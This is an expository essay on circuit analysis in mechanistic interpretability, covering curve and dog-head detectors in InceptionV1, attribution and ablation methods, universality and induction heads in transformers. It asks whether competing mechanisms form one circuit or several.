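# Circuits in neural networks, and whether competing mechanisms form one circuit or several

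## What a circuit is, and when two mechanisms count as one

Circuit analysis explains a trained neural network's behaviour by finding the parts of the network that produce it and examining the connections between them. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms a network has learned. Training produces these algorithms by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good, which leaves the algorithms encoded in the weights without labels.

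Researchers call a network's way of computing an answer a mechanism. A network often has more than one, and they can lead to different answers. For example, a language model may have memorised that Apple makes the iPhone and then receive a prompt containing the statement that Google makes it. Some components raise the score of "Apple", and others raise the score of "Google". These components could count as two circuits, or as one circuit whose parts have opposing effects, depending on what "circuit" means. Researchers have used the word in more than one sense.

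### The three claims of 2020

The current use of "circuit" goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on the image classifier InceptionV1. It claims that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in one layer (often just a single neuron). It also claims that weights connect features into circuits, and that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The last claim is known as universality.

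Olah and colleagues presented these claims under the heading "Three Speculative Claims". They modelled them on three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann's third claim turned out to be badly wrong, but they thought a strong statement was worth making even at that risk. They had worked examples to support the claims about features and circuits, but by their own account only anecdotal evidence for universality, which consisted of a couple of low-level features that kept appearing in different vision models. They thought circuit research could continue even if universality proved false, though researchers might then have to pick a handful of important models and study each from scratch. Distill, the online journal that published the essay, described the whole series as early-stage exploratory research.

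Universality has since become a less central assumption. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that many researchers work on the assumption that activations encode features, successive layers combine features in circuits, and circuits implement algorithms that people can understand. These assumptions don't require two networks to learn the same circuit, and sometimes networks learn different ones. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes 30 small recurrent networks that track parity, or whether a count is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set of hidden units that reliably carried the answer had two members in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

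Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for a property of the input, such as a curve, and for the neuron or direction that represents the property. It is clearer to use "feature" only for the property and to say "neuron" or "direction" for what represents it.

Olah and colleagues define a circuit as "a computational subgraph of a neural network", meaning a set of features and the weighted edges between them in the original network. In their essay's glossary, the nodes are neurons or directions, and an edge joins two nodes in adjacent layers. The definition doesn't refer to a task or behaviour, and it has no rule for where a circuit stops. Olah and colleagues also describe the features as "tightly linked", but they set no threshold, so any subgraph qualifies. This allowed them to treat two pathways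 that inhibit each other, one for dog heads facing left and one for dog heads facing right, as a single circuit.

Work on language models defined circuits in relation to a task. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) defines a circuit as the minimal subgraph that is faithful to the model's behaviour on a task, meaning that disabling the rest of the model leaves that behaviour unchanged. Such circuits generally take up no more than 5% of the model.

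### A transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) rewrites the architecture in an equivalent form that makes its graph easier to see. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding turns each token into a vector, which starts the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running sum that every component reads from and adds to. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by an MLP block.

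An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. Elhage and colleagues show that it does this through two separable computations. The head's QK circuit determines which positions it takes information from, and its OV circuit determines what effect that information has. In their usage, then, "circuit" can mean half of a single head. An MLP block processes each position separately and holds much of the model's memorised knowledge. After the last layer, an unembedding converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a final step turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

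Heads in the same layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added together. Information in the stream persists unless a later component deletes it, which it can do only by adding the negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this, perhaps to free up room. Cancellation may therefore be routine in a transformer, so opposition between components is, on its own, weak evidence of two rival computations.

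*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) formally defines the model as a directed graph *G* = (*N*, *E*). Each node is a component, such as head 10 of layer 6 or the MLP block of layer 5, and each edge is a direct causal pathway from one component to another. A circuit *C* is a subset of these nodes and edges. Because everything passes through the residual stream, a component can have an edge to any component in a later layer, whereas edges in the 2020 definition joined only neighbouring layers. The nodes in that definition were features, but here they are whole heads and blocks, each of which may have several functions.

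### Attribution, ablation and patching

Since the residual stream is a sum, a logit is a sum too. Write *x*₀ for the embedding at the last position, *aᵢ* for what component *i* adds there, and *uₜ* for the vector with which the unembedding scores token *t*. Then

logit(*t*) = *uₜ* · *x*₀ + Σᵢ *uₜ* · *aᵢ*

and the term *uₜ* · *aᵢ* is the logit attribution of component *i*: the amount by which its output directly raises or lowers the score of *t*. (Transformers also rescale the stream before this step. For any one input, researchers can treat the scale as fixed.)

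Two imaginary models complete the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and in each model only two heads matter, a copying head and a fact head. In the *parallel* model, the copying head adds 3 to the logit of "Google", and the fact head adds 2 to the logit of "Apple" whatever the copying head does. In the *chained* model, the copying head also adds 3 to the logit of "Google", but the fact head is in a later layer, where it reads the residual stream and subtracts 2 from the logit of whichever name the copying head wrote there. Both models answer "Google" by a margin of 1.

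| "Google" logit minus "Apple" logit | Parallel model | Chained model |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | +1 | +1 |
| Attribution of the copying head | +3 | +3 |
| Attribution of the fact head | −2 | −2 |
| After ablating the fact head | +3 | +3 |
| After ablating the copying head | −2 | 0 |

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero (as here), with an average, or with its value on another input. Only the last row distinguishes the models. Without the copying head, the parallel model favors "Apple", while the chained model favors neither answer because its fact head has nothing to subtract from. Attribution misses this difference because it measures only a head's direct effect on the logits, whereas ablation also captures effects through downstream components. Attributing the two logits separately would show that one fact head raises "Apple" and the other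 lowers "Google", but not what input either head uses.

Activation patching, which *The price of knowing how a network computes* calls an interchange intervention, replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. Suppose a researcher runs both models on a prompt that names Nokia, saves the output of the copying head, and inserts it into the Google run. In both models the 3 points move from "Google" to "Nokia", so the copying head evidently carries the name from the prompt. Ablating the head shows only that the answer depends on it. In the parallel model "Apple" keeps its 2 points, but in the chained model the fact head now subtracts 2 from "Nokia", which shows that it responds to the copied name.

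### Scoring a circuit

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they ask how much of the model's behaviour it reproduces alone. The faithfulness score in Rai and colleagues is

*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*G*) − *m*(∅))

where *m* is the gap between the logit of the correct answer and that of a counterfactual one, *G* is the full model, *C* is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and ∅ is the baseline with the circuit ablated as well. If the full model prefers the correct answer by 4, the baseline prefers the wrong one by 1, and the circuit prefers the correct one by 3, then *f* = (3 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8. A score of 1 matches the full model and 0 matches the baseline, but the scale continues past both ends.

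In the parallel model, with "Google" as the correct answer and a baseline of 0, a circuit made of the copying head alone scores 3. Adding the fact head lowers the score to 1, and the fact head alone scores −2. A researcher who wants the circuit to match the model therefore has to include the opposing fact head, while one who only wants to reach a minimum score can leave it out. According to Rai and colleagues, the usual procedure takes the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target, generally 80% or more. The number of mechanisms in the circuit can thus depend on a stopping rule that nobody chose with this question in mind.

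Rai and colleagues compare two circuits by the Jaccard similarity of their edges, which is the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number of distinct edges across the two.

*J* = |*E*₁ ∩ *E*₂| / |*E*₁ ∪ *E*₂|

If two circuits of 100 edges each share 40 edges, they have 160 distinct edges between them, so their overlap is 40/160 = 0.25, even though each circuit shares 40% of its edges with the other. By comparison, two random selections of 5% of a model's edges would overlap by about 0.026.

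### One circuit or two

Researchers have run prompts like the iPhone one through GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of openly released language models, and found heads that favour each answer. Whether these heads form one circuit or two depends on how "circuit" is defined. On an *inclusive* reading, a circuit is everything that determines a behaviour, including parts that favour different answers. The behaviour here is the model's choice between "Google" and "Apple", and both sets of heads affect it, so they form one circuit. On a *narrow* reading, a circuit is the set of parts that carry out one computation. Copying a name from the prompt and retrieving a fact are different computations, so the heads belong to two circuits that both affect the output.

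Formal definitions tend to favor the inclusive reading. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a circuit as a causal graph whose output equals the model's output on every input in the task. A graph without the fact heads would get the logits wrong, so those heads are part of the circuit. But the definition also admits a trivial graph that reproduces the whole computation without explaining any of it, so it can hardly settle how many mechanisms a circuit contains.

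*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) sets out three common criteria, faithfulness, completeness and minimality, which give different results in this case. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to keep behaving alike when researchers ablate parts of both. Removing the copying head from the parallel model makes it answer "Apple", but removing it from a circuit that lacks the fact head leaves nothing. Completeness therefore favours including the fact head. Minimality excludes components that the circuit's function does not need, and if that function is to produce "Google", the fact head works against it. *Evaluating Explanations* adds that most research studies individual circuits and seldom the relations between them, which may be why the ambiguity has lasted.

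### How philosophers bound a mechanism

Philosophers of science have argued over a similar problem in biology. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) defines a mechanism as a collection of entities whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon. This is broader than "one way of computing an answer", and an inclusive circuit would count. The roundworm *C. elegans* has a mechanism for backing away from a touch on the head, but there is no mechanism of the worm as a whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), relevance to the phenomenon determines a mechanism's boundaries, so a different phenomenon generally brings a different decomposition. The fact heads are therefore part of the mechanism that determines which company the model names, but not of the mechanism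 that repeats a name from the prompt, unless the copying relies on them.

Once the phenomenon is fixed, experiments can test which parts belong to its mechanism. Under Craver's 2007 mutual manipulability criterion, a part of a system is a component of the mechanism if changing the part changes the phenomenon and changing the phenomenon changes the part. Critics objected that the second condition makes no sense as a causal test, since nobody can intervene on a whole without also intervening on its parts. Baumgartner and Casini call this objection decisive in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*. The revision by Craver and colleagues treats a mechanism as a process between an input and an output, and requires three matched experimental results: inhibiting the part changes the output, stimulating the part produces the output, and starting the process normally activates the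 part. The part's activity must be of the same kind and in the same range in all three experiments.

An opposing head gives mixed results in these experiments. Inhibiting the fact head changes the lead of "Google", and giving the model the prompt activates the head, both as required. But stimulating the head makes the model output "Apple", which is a failure if the phenomenon is *answering "Google"* but not if it is *the size of the gap*. Even a failure would not exclude the head, because Craver and colleagues offer the experiments only as sufficient evidence, and they list inhibition among the matters that still need work.

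Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that convention inevitably plays a part in deciding where one mechanism ends and whether two are of the same type. Williams and colleagues apply this point to neural networks. They doubt that a network has one true decomposition, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. That seems right about the choice of phenomenon, but there are still facts to find. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Herbert Simon's idea of nearly decomposable systems, whose parts interact more strongly with one another than with anything outside. A researcher can measure whether copying heads and fact heads are nearly decomposable in this sense.

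Others have applied the philosophy to interpretability more directly. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, read the work on curve detectors in InceptionV1 as a mechanistic explanation like those in the life sciences: the researchers broke the task into sub-functions, located each in the network, and rebuilt the circuit by hand. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, connect such explanations to piecemeal intervention, which alters one posited part at a time to learn what it contributes. *The Neuroscience Lens*, an online essay, applies mutual manipulability to ablation and argues that researchers rarely test the top-down half, which it takes to mean training a behaviour away and checking whether the component changes. That criticism is fair if the test has to be this demanding. But the top-down experiment Craver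 and colleagues describe only involves starting the process and recording the part, which researchers already do when they run a prompt and record a head's activity.

### Four tests

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether two mechanisms form one circuit, and each can mislead.

Shared parts are the easiest to measure, because researchers can find a circuit for each mechanism and compute the edge overlap. But two circuits may share edges that would be used for any sentence, and two heads in different layers may do the same job without sharing an edge. Rai and colleagues compared circuits for different versions of the same task. The median overlap was 0.45 when neither circuit worked on the other's inputs and 0.54 when both did, which is a small difference to use in deciding whether two mechanisms count as one. The circuits themselves are also unstable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites evidence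 that one common discovery method returns markedly different circuits when researchers paraphrase the prompts.

A transfer test checks whether a circuit found on one set of inputs stays faithful on another. In the iPhone case, a researcher could find a memory circuit on prompts that don't contradict the fact and a copying circuit on prompts about invented products, then test each on the other's prompts. If only one circuit transfers, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may be distinct and partly overlap, as Rai and colleagues note. Success in both directions can be misleading, since a circuit that combines two mechanisms will pass on the inputs of both. Failure may be partly due to the scoring, because *Certified Circuits* also reports that common faithfulness measures are sensitive to evaluation choices. Finally, circuits found on prompts that isolate each competing mechanism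 may not describe what happens when both are active at once.

Another test is whether a researcher can ablate each mechanism while the other survives. In the parallel model, either survives the loss of the other. In the chained model, copying survives the loss of the fact head, but the fact head's effect does not survive the loss of copying. Redundancy is a common source of error in this test. Craver and colleagues give the example of the kidneys, either of which can regulate the concentration of the blood, so removing one shows no effect even though it was contributing. Ablating a copying head would likewise show no effect in a model with a spare. *The Neuroscience Lens* argues that ablation may also overstate how irreplaceable a part was, because the network never gets to readjust around the loss. If both mechanisms rely on the same early components, ablating those destroys both, however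 separate the later stages are. Even a clean result doesn't settle whether the mechanisms form one circuit, since both kidneys belong to one system for regulating the blood even though a surgeon can remove either one.

Finally, one mechanism depends on another if it reads the other's output. Researchers can check this directly by patching a single edge, for instance by removing the copying head's contribution from the residual stream given to the fact head, while every other component receives the normal stream. If the fact head's output changes, it was reading the copying head's output. The check misses influence that travels through a third component and dependence that appears only on untested inputs. It can also detect effects too small to matter, because every later component receives the whole stream and some slight effect is nearly always present, so researchers have to decide how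 large an effect counts. A negative result doesn't rule out a single circuit on the inclusive reading, since in the parallel model neither head influences the other but the model's answer still depends on both.

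## Curve and dog-head detectors in an image classifier

Olah and colleagues took their first worked examples of circuits from InceptionV1, a network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into categories, about a hundred of which are kinds of dog. It has around 10,000 neurons and is convolutional, meaning that each neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. An earlier neuron excites a later one through a positive weight and inhibits it through a negative weight. A step called ReLU sets a neuron's output to zero if its weighted sum is negative.

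### Evidence that ten neurons detect curves

Ten neurons in layer 3b, fairly early in the network, seem to respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Training rewarded only correct classification, so nothing required such neurons to form. In 2020, many researchers doubted that neurons like these detect what they appear to. Some thought image classifiers respond mainly to texture, and others thought earlier studies had misread the neurons.

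In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) argued that the ten neurons fire because of curves themselves, not something that tends to accompany curves; that they respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures; that they have no second function; and that together they cover every orientation.

The evidence for the first claim comes mainly from feature visualisation, which starts with random noise and adjusts the pixels to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible. Everything in the final image is there because it increased the firing. For these neurons the result was always a curve, even when the procedure also favoured varied images. But feature visualisation shows only what makes a neuron fire very strongly, and the neuron could still respond weakly to something else.

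Cammarata and colleagues looked at ImageNet photographs across the whole activity range of one neuron, 3b:379, which fires in about 11% of cases. The photographs that excited it most contained curves in the expected orientation, while those that excited it weakly contained flatter or slightly rotated curves. Those that inhibited it most contained curves more than 45 degrees away from its orientation. However, many of the top photographs showed clocks, so the neuron might have been a clock detector. Before the ReLU step, a neuron's value is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so the researchers could calculate exactly what each earlier neuron contributed. When they turned these contributions back into images, they saw curves.

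Nick Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded. His labels matched the strong activations well, but the match was less clear for weak activations, which are far more common. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the photographs when weighted by how much each level of activation adds to the neuron's average output. Cammarata and colleagues put the rest down to labelling errors and noisy images, and their attribution images revealed faint curves that the labelling had missed. That explanation is reasonable, but the claim that the neuron has no second function is still less secure than the others, because one author labelled images for only one neuron.

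The remaining experiments varied the curves directly. When the researchers rotated photographs that excited one neuron, its response weakened and the neuron for the next orientation responded more strongly. Simple drawings of curves drove the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation, and changes of colour made little difference. Drawings of angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the corners became rounder, so the neurons were not just responding to any shape with the right orientation. The tests also showed that barely visible changes to a drawing could shift the response by several standard deviations, and that the ten neurons left two large gaps in the range of orientations. Neurons that respond to two orientations help to fill these gaps, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports further curve detectors in the gaps that were not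 apparent in individual neurons.

### Reading and rewriting the weights

The experiments so far show what each neuron responds to, but a circuit explanation also has to account for how the neuron computes that response. The curve neurons in 3b get their input mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the layer before. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects each earlier neuron to each later one. Between two curve neurons with the same orientation, the positive weights in this grid lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later neuron therefore fires when the earlier one detects a matching piece of curve at each point along the arc. Earlier neurons for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc.

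This inhibition may remove what Cammarata and colleagues call echoes, which are weak responses by curve neurons in the earlier layer to curves turned by 180 degrees. The neurons in 3b have no echoes, as one would expect if the earlier neurons for the opposite orientation cancel them. So even the simplest example contains parts that oppose each other, and nobody has suggested splitting it into separate excitatory and inhibitory circuits.

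The pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the later neuron, a property Olah and colleagues call equivariance. This makes the circuit much easier to describe, because a researcher who understands one detector roughly understands them all. Their description is incomplete, because many smaller weights have no known role and the grids they display multiply two successive sets of weights together, ignoring the ReLU between them.

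A demanding test of a circuit description is to build the circuit from it. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues set a network's weights by hand, using the algorithm they had found in InceptionV1. The hand-built neurons responded approximately as InceptionV1's did to drawings with a range of radii and orientations, but they were less robust to changes in colour and texture. In a 2021 podcast interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that researchers can also replace the part of the original network they have understood with hand-written weights.

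This success shows that the algorithm is sufficient to detect curves, but not that InceptionV1 uses the same neurons for nothing else. A different algorithm might also have matched the responses, but the case for this one is good because the researchers first found it in the weights rather than simply fitting a new network to the outputs.

### Two dog-head pathways

The dog-head circuit is larger and spans four layers. Over three of them, InceptionV1 has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. At each step, neurons in a pathway excite the next neurons in the same pathway and inhibit their counterparts in the other. Neurons that detect a head together with a neck respond only if the head is on the correct side. In the last step, both pathways excite neurons that respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. The regions of excitation for the two pathways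 extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts meet at the same point.

Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". They were surprised that training had produced it, because the network could have detected any jumble of eyes, fur and snout without tracking direction. They also note that some parts of a head influence the later detectors more directly, bypassing both pathways.

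A simplified version shows what the inhibition does. Let *L*₁ and *R*₁ be the activations of a left-facing and a right-facing unit in one layer, and let each inhibit the other's successor at full strength:

*L*₂ = max(0, *L*₁ − *R*₁)

*R*₂ = max(0, *R*₁ − *L*₁)

*U* = *L*₂ + *R*₂

*U* is a unit that responds to either direction. The numbers below are invented, and the last column shows the effect of ablating the right-facing pathway by setting *R*₁ to zero.

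| Evidence at one position in the image | *L*₁ | *R*₁ | *U*, intact | *U*, right pathway ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear left-facing head | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear right-facing head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mostly left-facing, ambiguous | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Equally strong in both directions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The unit responds to either case alone but not to both together, like the logical operation XOR. Olah and colleagues say only that the real circuit has some XOR-like properties, so its inhibition is probably incomplete.

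Each pathway therefore depends on the other, since the right-facing neurons one layer earlier partly determine a left-facing neuron's activation. The dependence test is meant to detect this, but its result varies with the image. For a clear left-facing head, ablating the right pathway changes nothing in the table, so a researcher who used only clear photographs would conclude that the pathways are independent. Olah and colleagues based their account on the weights, and planned to test it in a later article by editing those weights.

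The test of shared parts is harder to apply, because the answer depends on whether inhibitory edges count. Suppose a third pair of units, *L*₃ and *R*₃, continues the pattern. If a circuit includes only excitatory edges, the path to *L*₃ and the path to *R*₃ have no edges in common, so their overlap is 0. If it includes everything that affects the final unit, each path has the two edges that lead directly to its final unit and the four edges between the first and second pairs. The paths then share four of eight distinct edges, an overlap of 0.5. Both values are correct, but only the second comes from a graph that predicts the units' activations on ambiguous images.

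Olah and colleagues sensibly count the two pathways as one circuit. In the 2021 interview, Olah described a circuit as a partial program that builds later features from earlier ones. Here the later feature is a dog's head facing in any direction. The pathways compete over the direction, but both help to detect the dog's head. In the iPhone prompt from the previous section, the competing attention heads support different final answers, so they have no shared result of this kind.

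### A car detector spread over dog neurons

Both examples rely on neurons that each represent one recognisable thing. InceptionV1 also has polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One of them, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation produces whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts separately, which suggests that the neuron is not detecting a subtle property that cats and cars share.

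A third circuit may show how such neurons arise. A neuron in layer 4c detects cars by responding to windows in the upper part of its field and wheels in the lower part. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping an equally clean car neuron. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and suggest it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons. A layer of *n* neurons can have only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are almost at right angles.

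Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear in the same place. If a car activates three neurons that each detect a different kind of dog, a later neuron that fires only when all three are active would detect cars and ignore most pictures of a dog. It would fire wrongly if all three kinds of dog appeared together, but that may be rare enough to justify using fewer neurons.

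Polysemantic neurons threaten the claim that features are the fundamental units of a network. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, which a researcher can't interpret separately. The claim can still hold, because Olah and colleagues allowed a feature to be a direction across several neurons. But researchers then need a way to find the directions, and the claim becomes harder to refute, since a failure to find meaningful directions could always mean that they had looked in the wrong place. In their 2020 essay, Olah and colleagues could only hope for a method of unfolding such neurons into separate features. Learned features are one later attempt, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent features people can understand.

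Superposition also affects the count of circuits. A car circuit and a dog circuit may share many neurons even though their computations are unrelated, and the overlap would exist only because the network reuses neurons to save space.

### Do other networks learn the same circuits?

In 2020, the anecdotal evidence for universality came from curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. Olah and colleagues said that stronger evidence would require finding matching features in several layers of several networks, then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them. Similar responses are not enough, because two neurons in different networks can respond similarly and still detect different things, as a detector of fur and a detector of dogs' bodies might.

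*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) partly meets this standard. Fifteen neurons in layer 3a of InceptionV1 respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, a contrast that often marks the edge of an object against a blurred background. Researchers had not expected to find them, which suggests that the method can discover features people have not already thought of. The strongest weights into these neurons come from two groups in the previous layer, one responding to fine detail and the other to smooth areas, and each detector places the two groups on opposite sides. Similar detectors appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. The researchers also analysed the weights in AlexNet, an InceptionV3 and a ResNet, and found the same two groups. These networks therefore resemble each other in how they construct the feature,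 although this was shown only for one small family of neurons and one step of construction.

All these networks learned from photographs, and the interviewer in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* asked whether the shared features might simply reflect similar training images. Olah replied that networks trained on buildings and scenes, without the cats and dogs, develop many of the same early features. This answers the objection for the early layers, but it still largely applies to the later ones, which differ more. The scene networks, for instance, have neurons for the angle of view on a building and lack the many dog neurons.

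Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, could compare networks more precisely because they worked out the whole algorithm. They trained small networks on group composition, which means combining two operations into the single operation that has the same effect. One example is addition modulo 113, where totals wrap round as hours do on a clock. A network turns the inputs *a* and *b* into rotations, combines the rotations, and gives each possible answer *c* a score proportional to

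2 cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

This is greatest when *c* is the correct answer. The whole number *k* sets how far each step rotates, and any *k* from 1 to 112 works. For more complicated groups, matrices replace the rotations. Mathematicians call each such set of matrices a representation of the group.

Networks with different architectures consistently learned this algorithm, but the random starting point affected which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports weak universality, in which networks share general principles, and counts against strong universality, in which they share particular features and circuits. It is unclear how far results from such small networks carry over to image classifiers. The small networks' task allows many equally good representations, whereas natural images may allow fewer, at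 least for early features such as lines and curves.

They describe the algorithm as a family of independent circuits, one for each representation, whose scores a network adds together. They looked most closely at a network that combined rearrangements of five objects, of which there are 120, using two representations. One only distinguishes rearrangements that take an even number of swaps from those that take an odd number, which narrows the answer to 60 candidates. The other can identify the answer by itself. Together they explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and scoring answers with only these two representations reduced the network's loss on new examples by 70%.

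Chughtai and colleagues count these two computations as separate circuits although they support the same answer, while Olah and colleagues count the two dog-head pathways as one circuit although they inhibit each other. Whether the mechanisms oppose each other evidently didn't decide the count in either case. Whether they depend on each other fits both decisions better. Each dog-head pathway receives input from the other, while the two computations that Chughtai and colleagues describe use largely separate groups of neurons and are combined only when the network adds up their scores.

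Olah and colleagues had written that finding a feature in brains after artificial networks had predicted it would be extremely strong evidence for universality, and they mentioned high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in living mice. The researchers recorded neurons in the visual cortex while mice viewed 5,100 natural images, trained a network to predict the responses, and used it to generate 20 varied images that should strongly excite each neuron. For many neurons, one part of the visual field required a fixed, low-frequency pattern, while the other accepted shifted versions of a high-frequency texture. When the researchers showed generated images to the same mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the single best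 image across 500 neurons, compared with the predicted 85%.

The photographs that excited these mouse neurons most tended to contain object boundaries, which is also where the detectors in InceptionV1 are most useful. Similar training images are a less convincing explanation for this match than for a match between two classifiers, because the mouse was not trained on ImageNet. The match is inexact, because the mouse neurons need a particular pattern on the low-frequency side, while InceptionV1's detectors respond to smooth areas more generally. It is also a match between features rather than between the connections that produce them. In a separate dataset of mapped connections, Ding and colleagues found that neurons tend to tolerate more variation than the neurons that feed into them. This resembles how InceptionV1 builds its general dog-head detector, but it doesn't establish that the mouse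 builds its boundary neurons from the same two components.

### Early objections

Olah and colleagues expected critics to call this research too qualitative to be scientific. They replied that the discovery of cells was also qualitative, and that claims about circuits can be refuted, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when the weights change. The second reply is better, because many qualitative observations lead nowhere and the example of cells shows only that such work can succeed. Hand-written curve detectors provided a test of this kind, but the dog-head account still lacked one in 2020.

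Scale was a more serious problem, and Olah called it the main downside of circuits in the 2021 interview. The largest circuit that researchers had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He hoped that recurring patterns such as equivariance would simplify the work, that researchers would find larger structures made of many circuits, and that society might pay for a great deal of human labour if the stakes were high enough. The last option looks expensive, given the months spent on ten neurons. Equivariance helped so much with curves because a rotated curve is still a curve, but sentences have no obvious equivalent of rotation.

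## Copying from the prompt: induction heads

Circuits in language models depend on attention heads, which have no counterpart in InceptionV1. In the iPhone prompt, the name "Google" appears several tokens before the position where the model predicts the answer, so an attention head has to move it there. The best understood head of this kind is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in a transformer with only two layers and no MLP blocks, where they could work out the mechanism from the weights.

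### The QK and OV circuits

An attention head has four weight matrices, written here as *Q*, *K*, *V* and *O*. Let *xᵢ* be the residual stream at position *i*. Multiplying it by *Q* gives a vector called a query, and multiplying it by *K* gives one called a key. The head scores each pair of positions by the dot product of one position's query and the other's key:

score(*i*, *j*) = (*Q xᵢ*) · (*K xⱼ*) = *xᵢᵀ QᵀK xⱼ*

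A function called softmax turns the scores for position *i* into attention weights *aᵢⱼ*, which are positive and add up to 1. A head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight. It then adds this vector to the residual stream at position *i*:

Σⱼ *aᵢⱼ OV xⱼ*

*Q* and *K* affect the result only through their product *QᵀK*, the core of the QK circuit, which sets the attention weights. *O* and *V* affect it only through *OV*, the core of the OV circuit, which sets what the head adds. Each circuit is half of a head, so a behaviour that needs two heads involves four circuits in this sense.

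In the first layer, researchers can write both circuits as tables with one entry for each pair of tokens. If *E* is the embedding matrix and *U* the unembedding matrix, *EᵀQᵀKE* gives the attention scores, and *UOVE* shows how much attending to one token changes the logit of another. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries.

Separating the two circuits explains some odd errors. One head in a one-layer model might raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit relates "keep" to "in" and "at", and its OV circuit relates "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but no part of the head relates all three words. The head must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found errors like this in the weights.

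*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* uses the eigenvalues of *UOVE* to find heads that copy. A positive eigenvalue means that some weighted combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination, so a head with mostly positive eigenvalues probably copies what it attends to. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied. The measure isn't conclusive, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens lower their own logits.

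### Two steps to copy a name

An attention head in a one-layer model can copy from the prompt by raising the logit of an earlier token that often follows the current one, but it can't take into account what came before that token in the prompt. An induction head can, using the output of a head in an earlier layer.

Consider the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and suppose that each word and punctuation mark is one token.

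| Head | Position where it writes | Position it attends to | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head, earlier layer | "Google" | First "by" | A record that "by" came before this token |
| Induction head, later layer | Second "by" | "Google" | A higher logit for "Google" |

The previous-token head makes a record of this kind at every position. The induction head then compares the current token, "by", with these records and finds a match at "Google". It doesn't match the first "by", because the record there is "developed".

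The match depends on composition, in which a later head reads an earlier head's output. If the previous-token head has matrices *Oₚ* and *Vₚ* and attends entirely to the position before, it adds *OₚVₚ xⱼ₋₁* at position *j*. This becomes part of the induction head's key, and the score gains the term

*xᵢᵀ QᵀK OₚVₚ xⱼ₋₁*

which is large when the tokens at positions *i* and *j* − 1 are the same. Suppose that the score is 5 at "Google" and 0 at the other eleven positions. Softmax then gives "Google" a weight of *e*⁵/(*e*⁵ + 11), or about 0.93, and the OV circuit copies it.

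Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the earlier head's output enters through the key. In Q-composition it enters through the query, which also changes where the later head attends. In V-composition it enters through the value, the vector *V xⱼ* that the later head moves, so the two heads act like a single new head that moves information twice.

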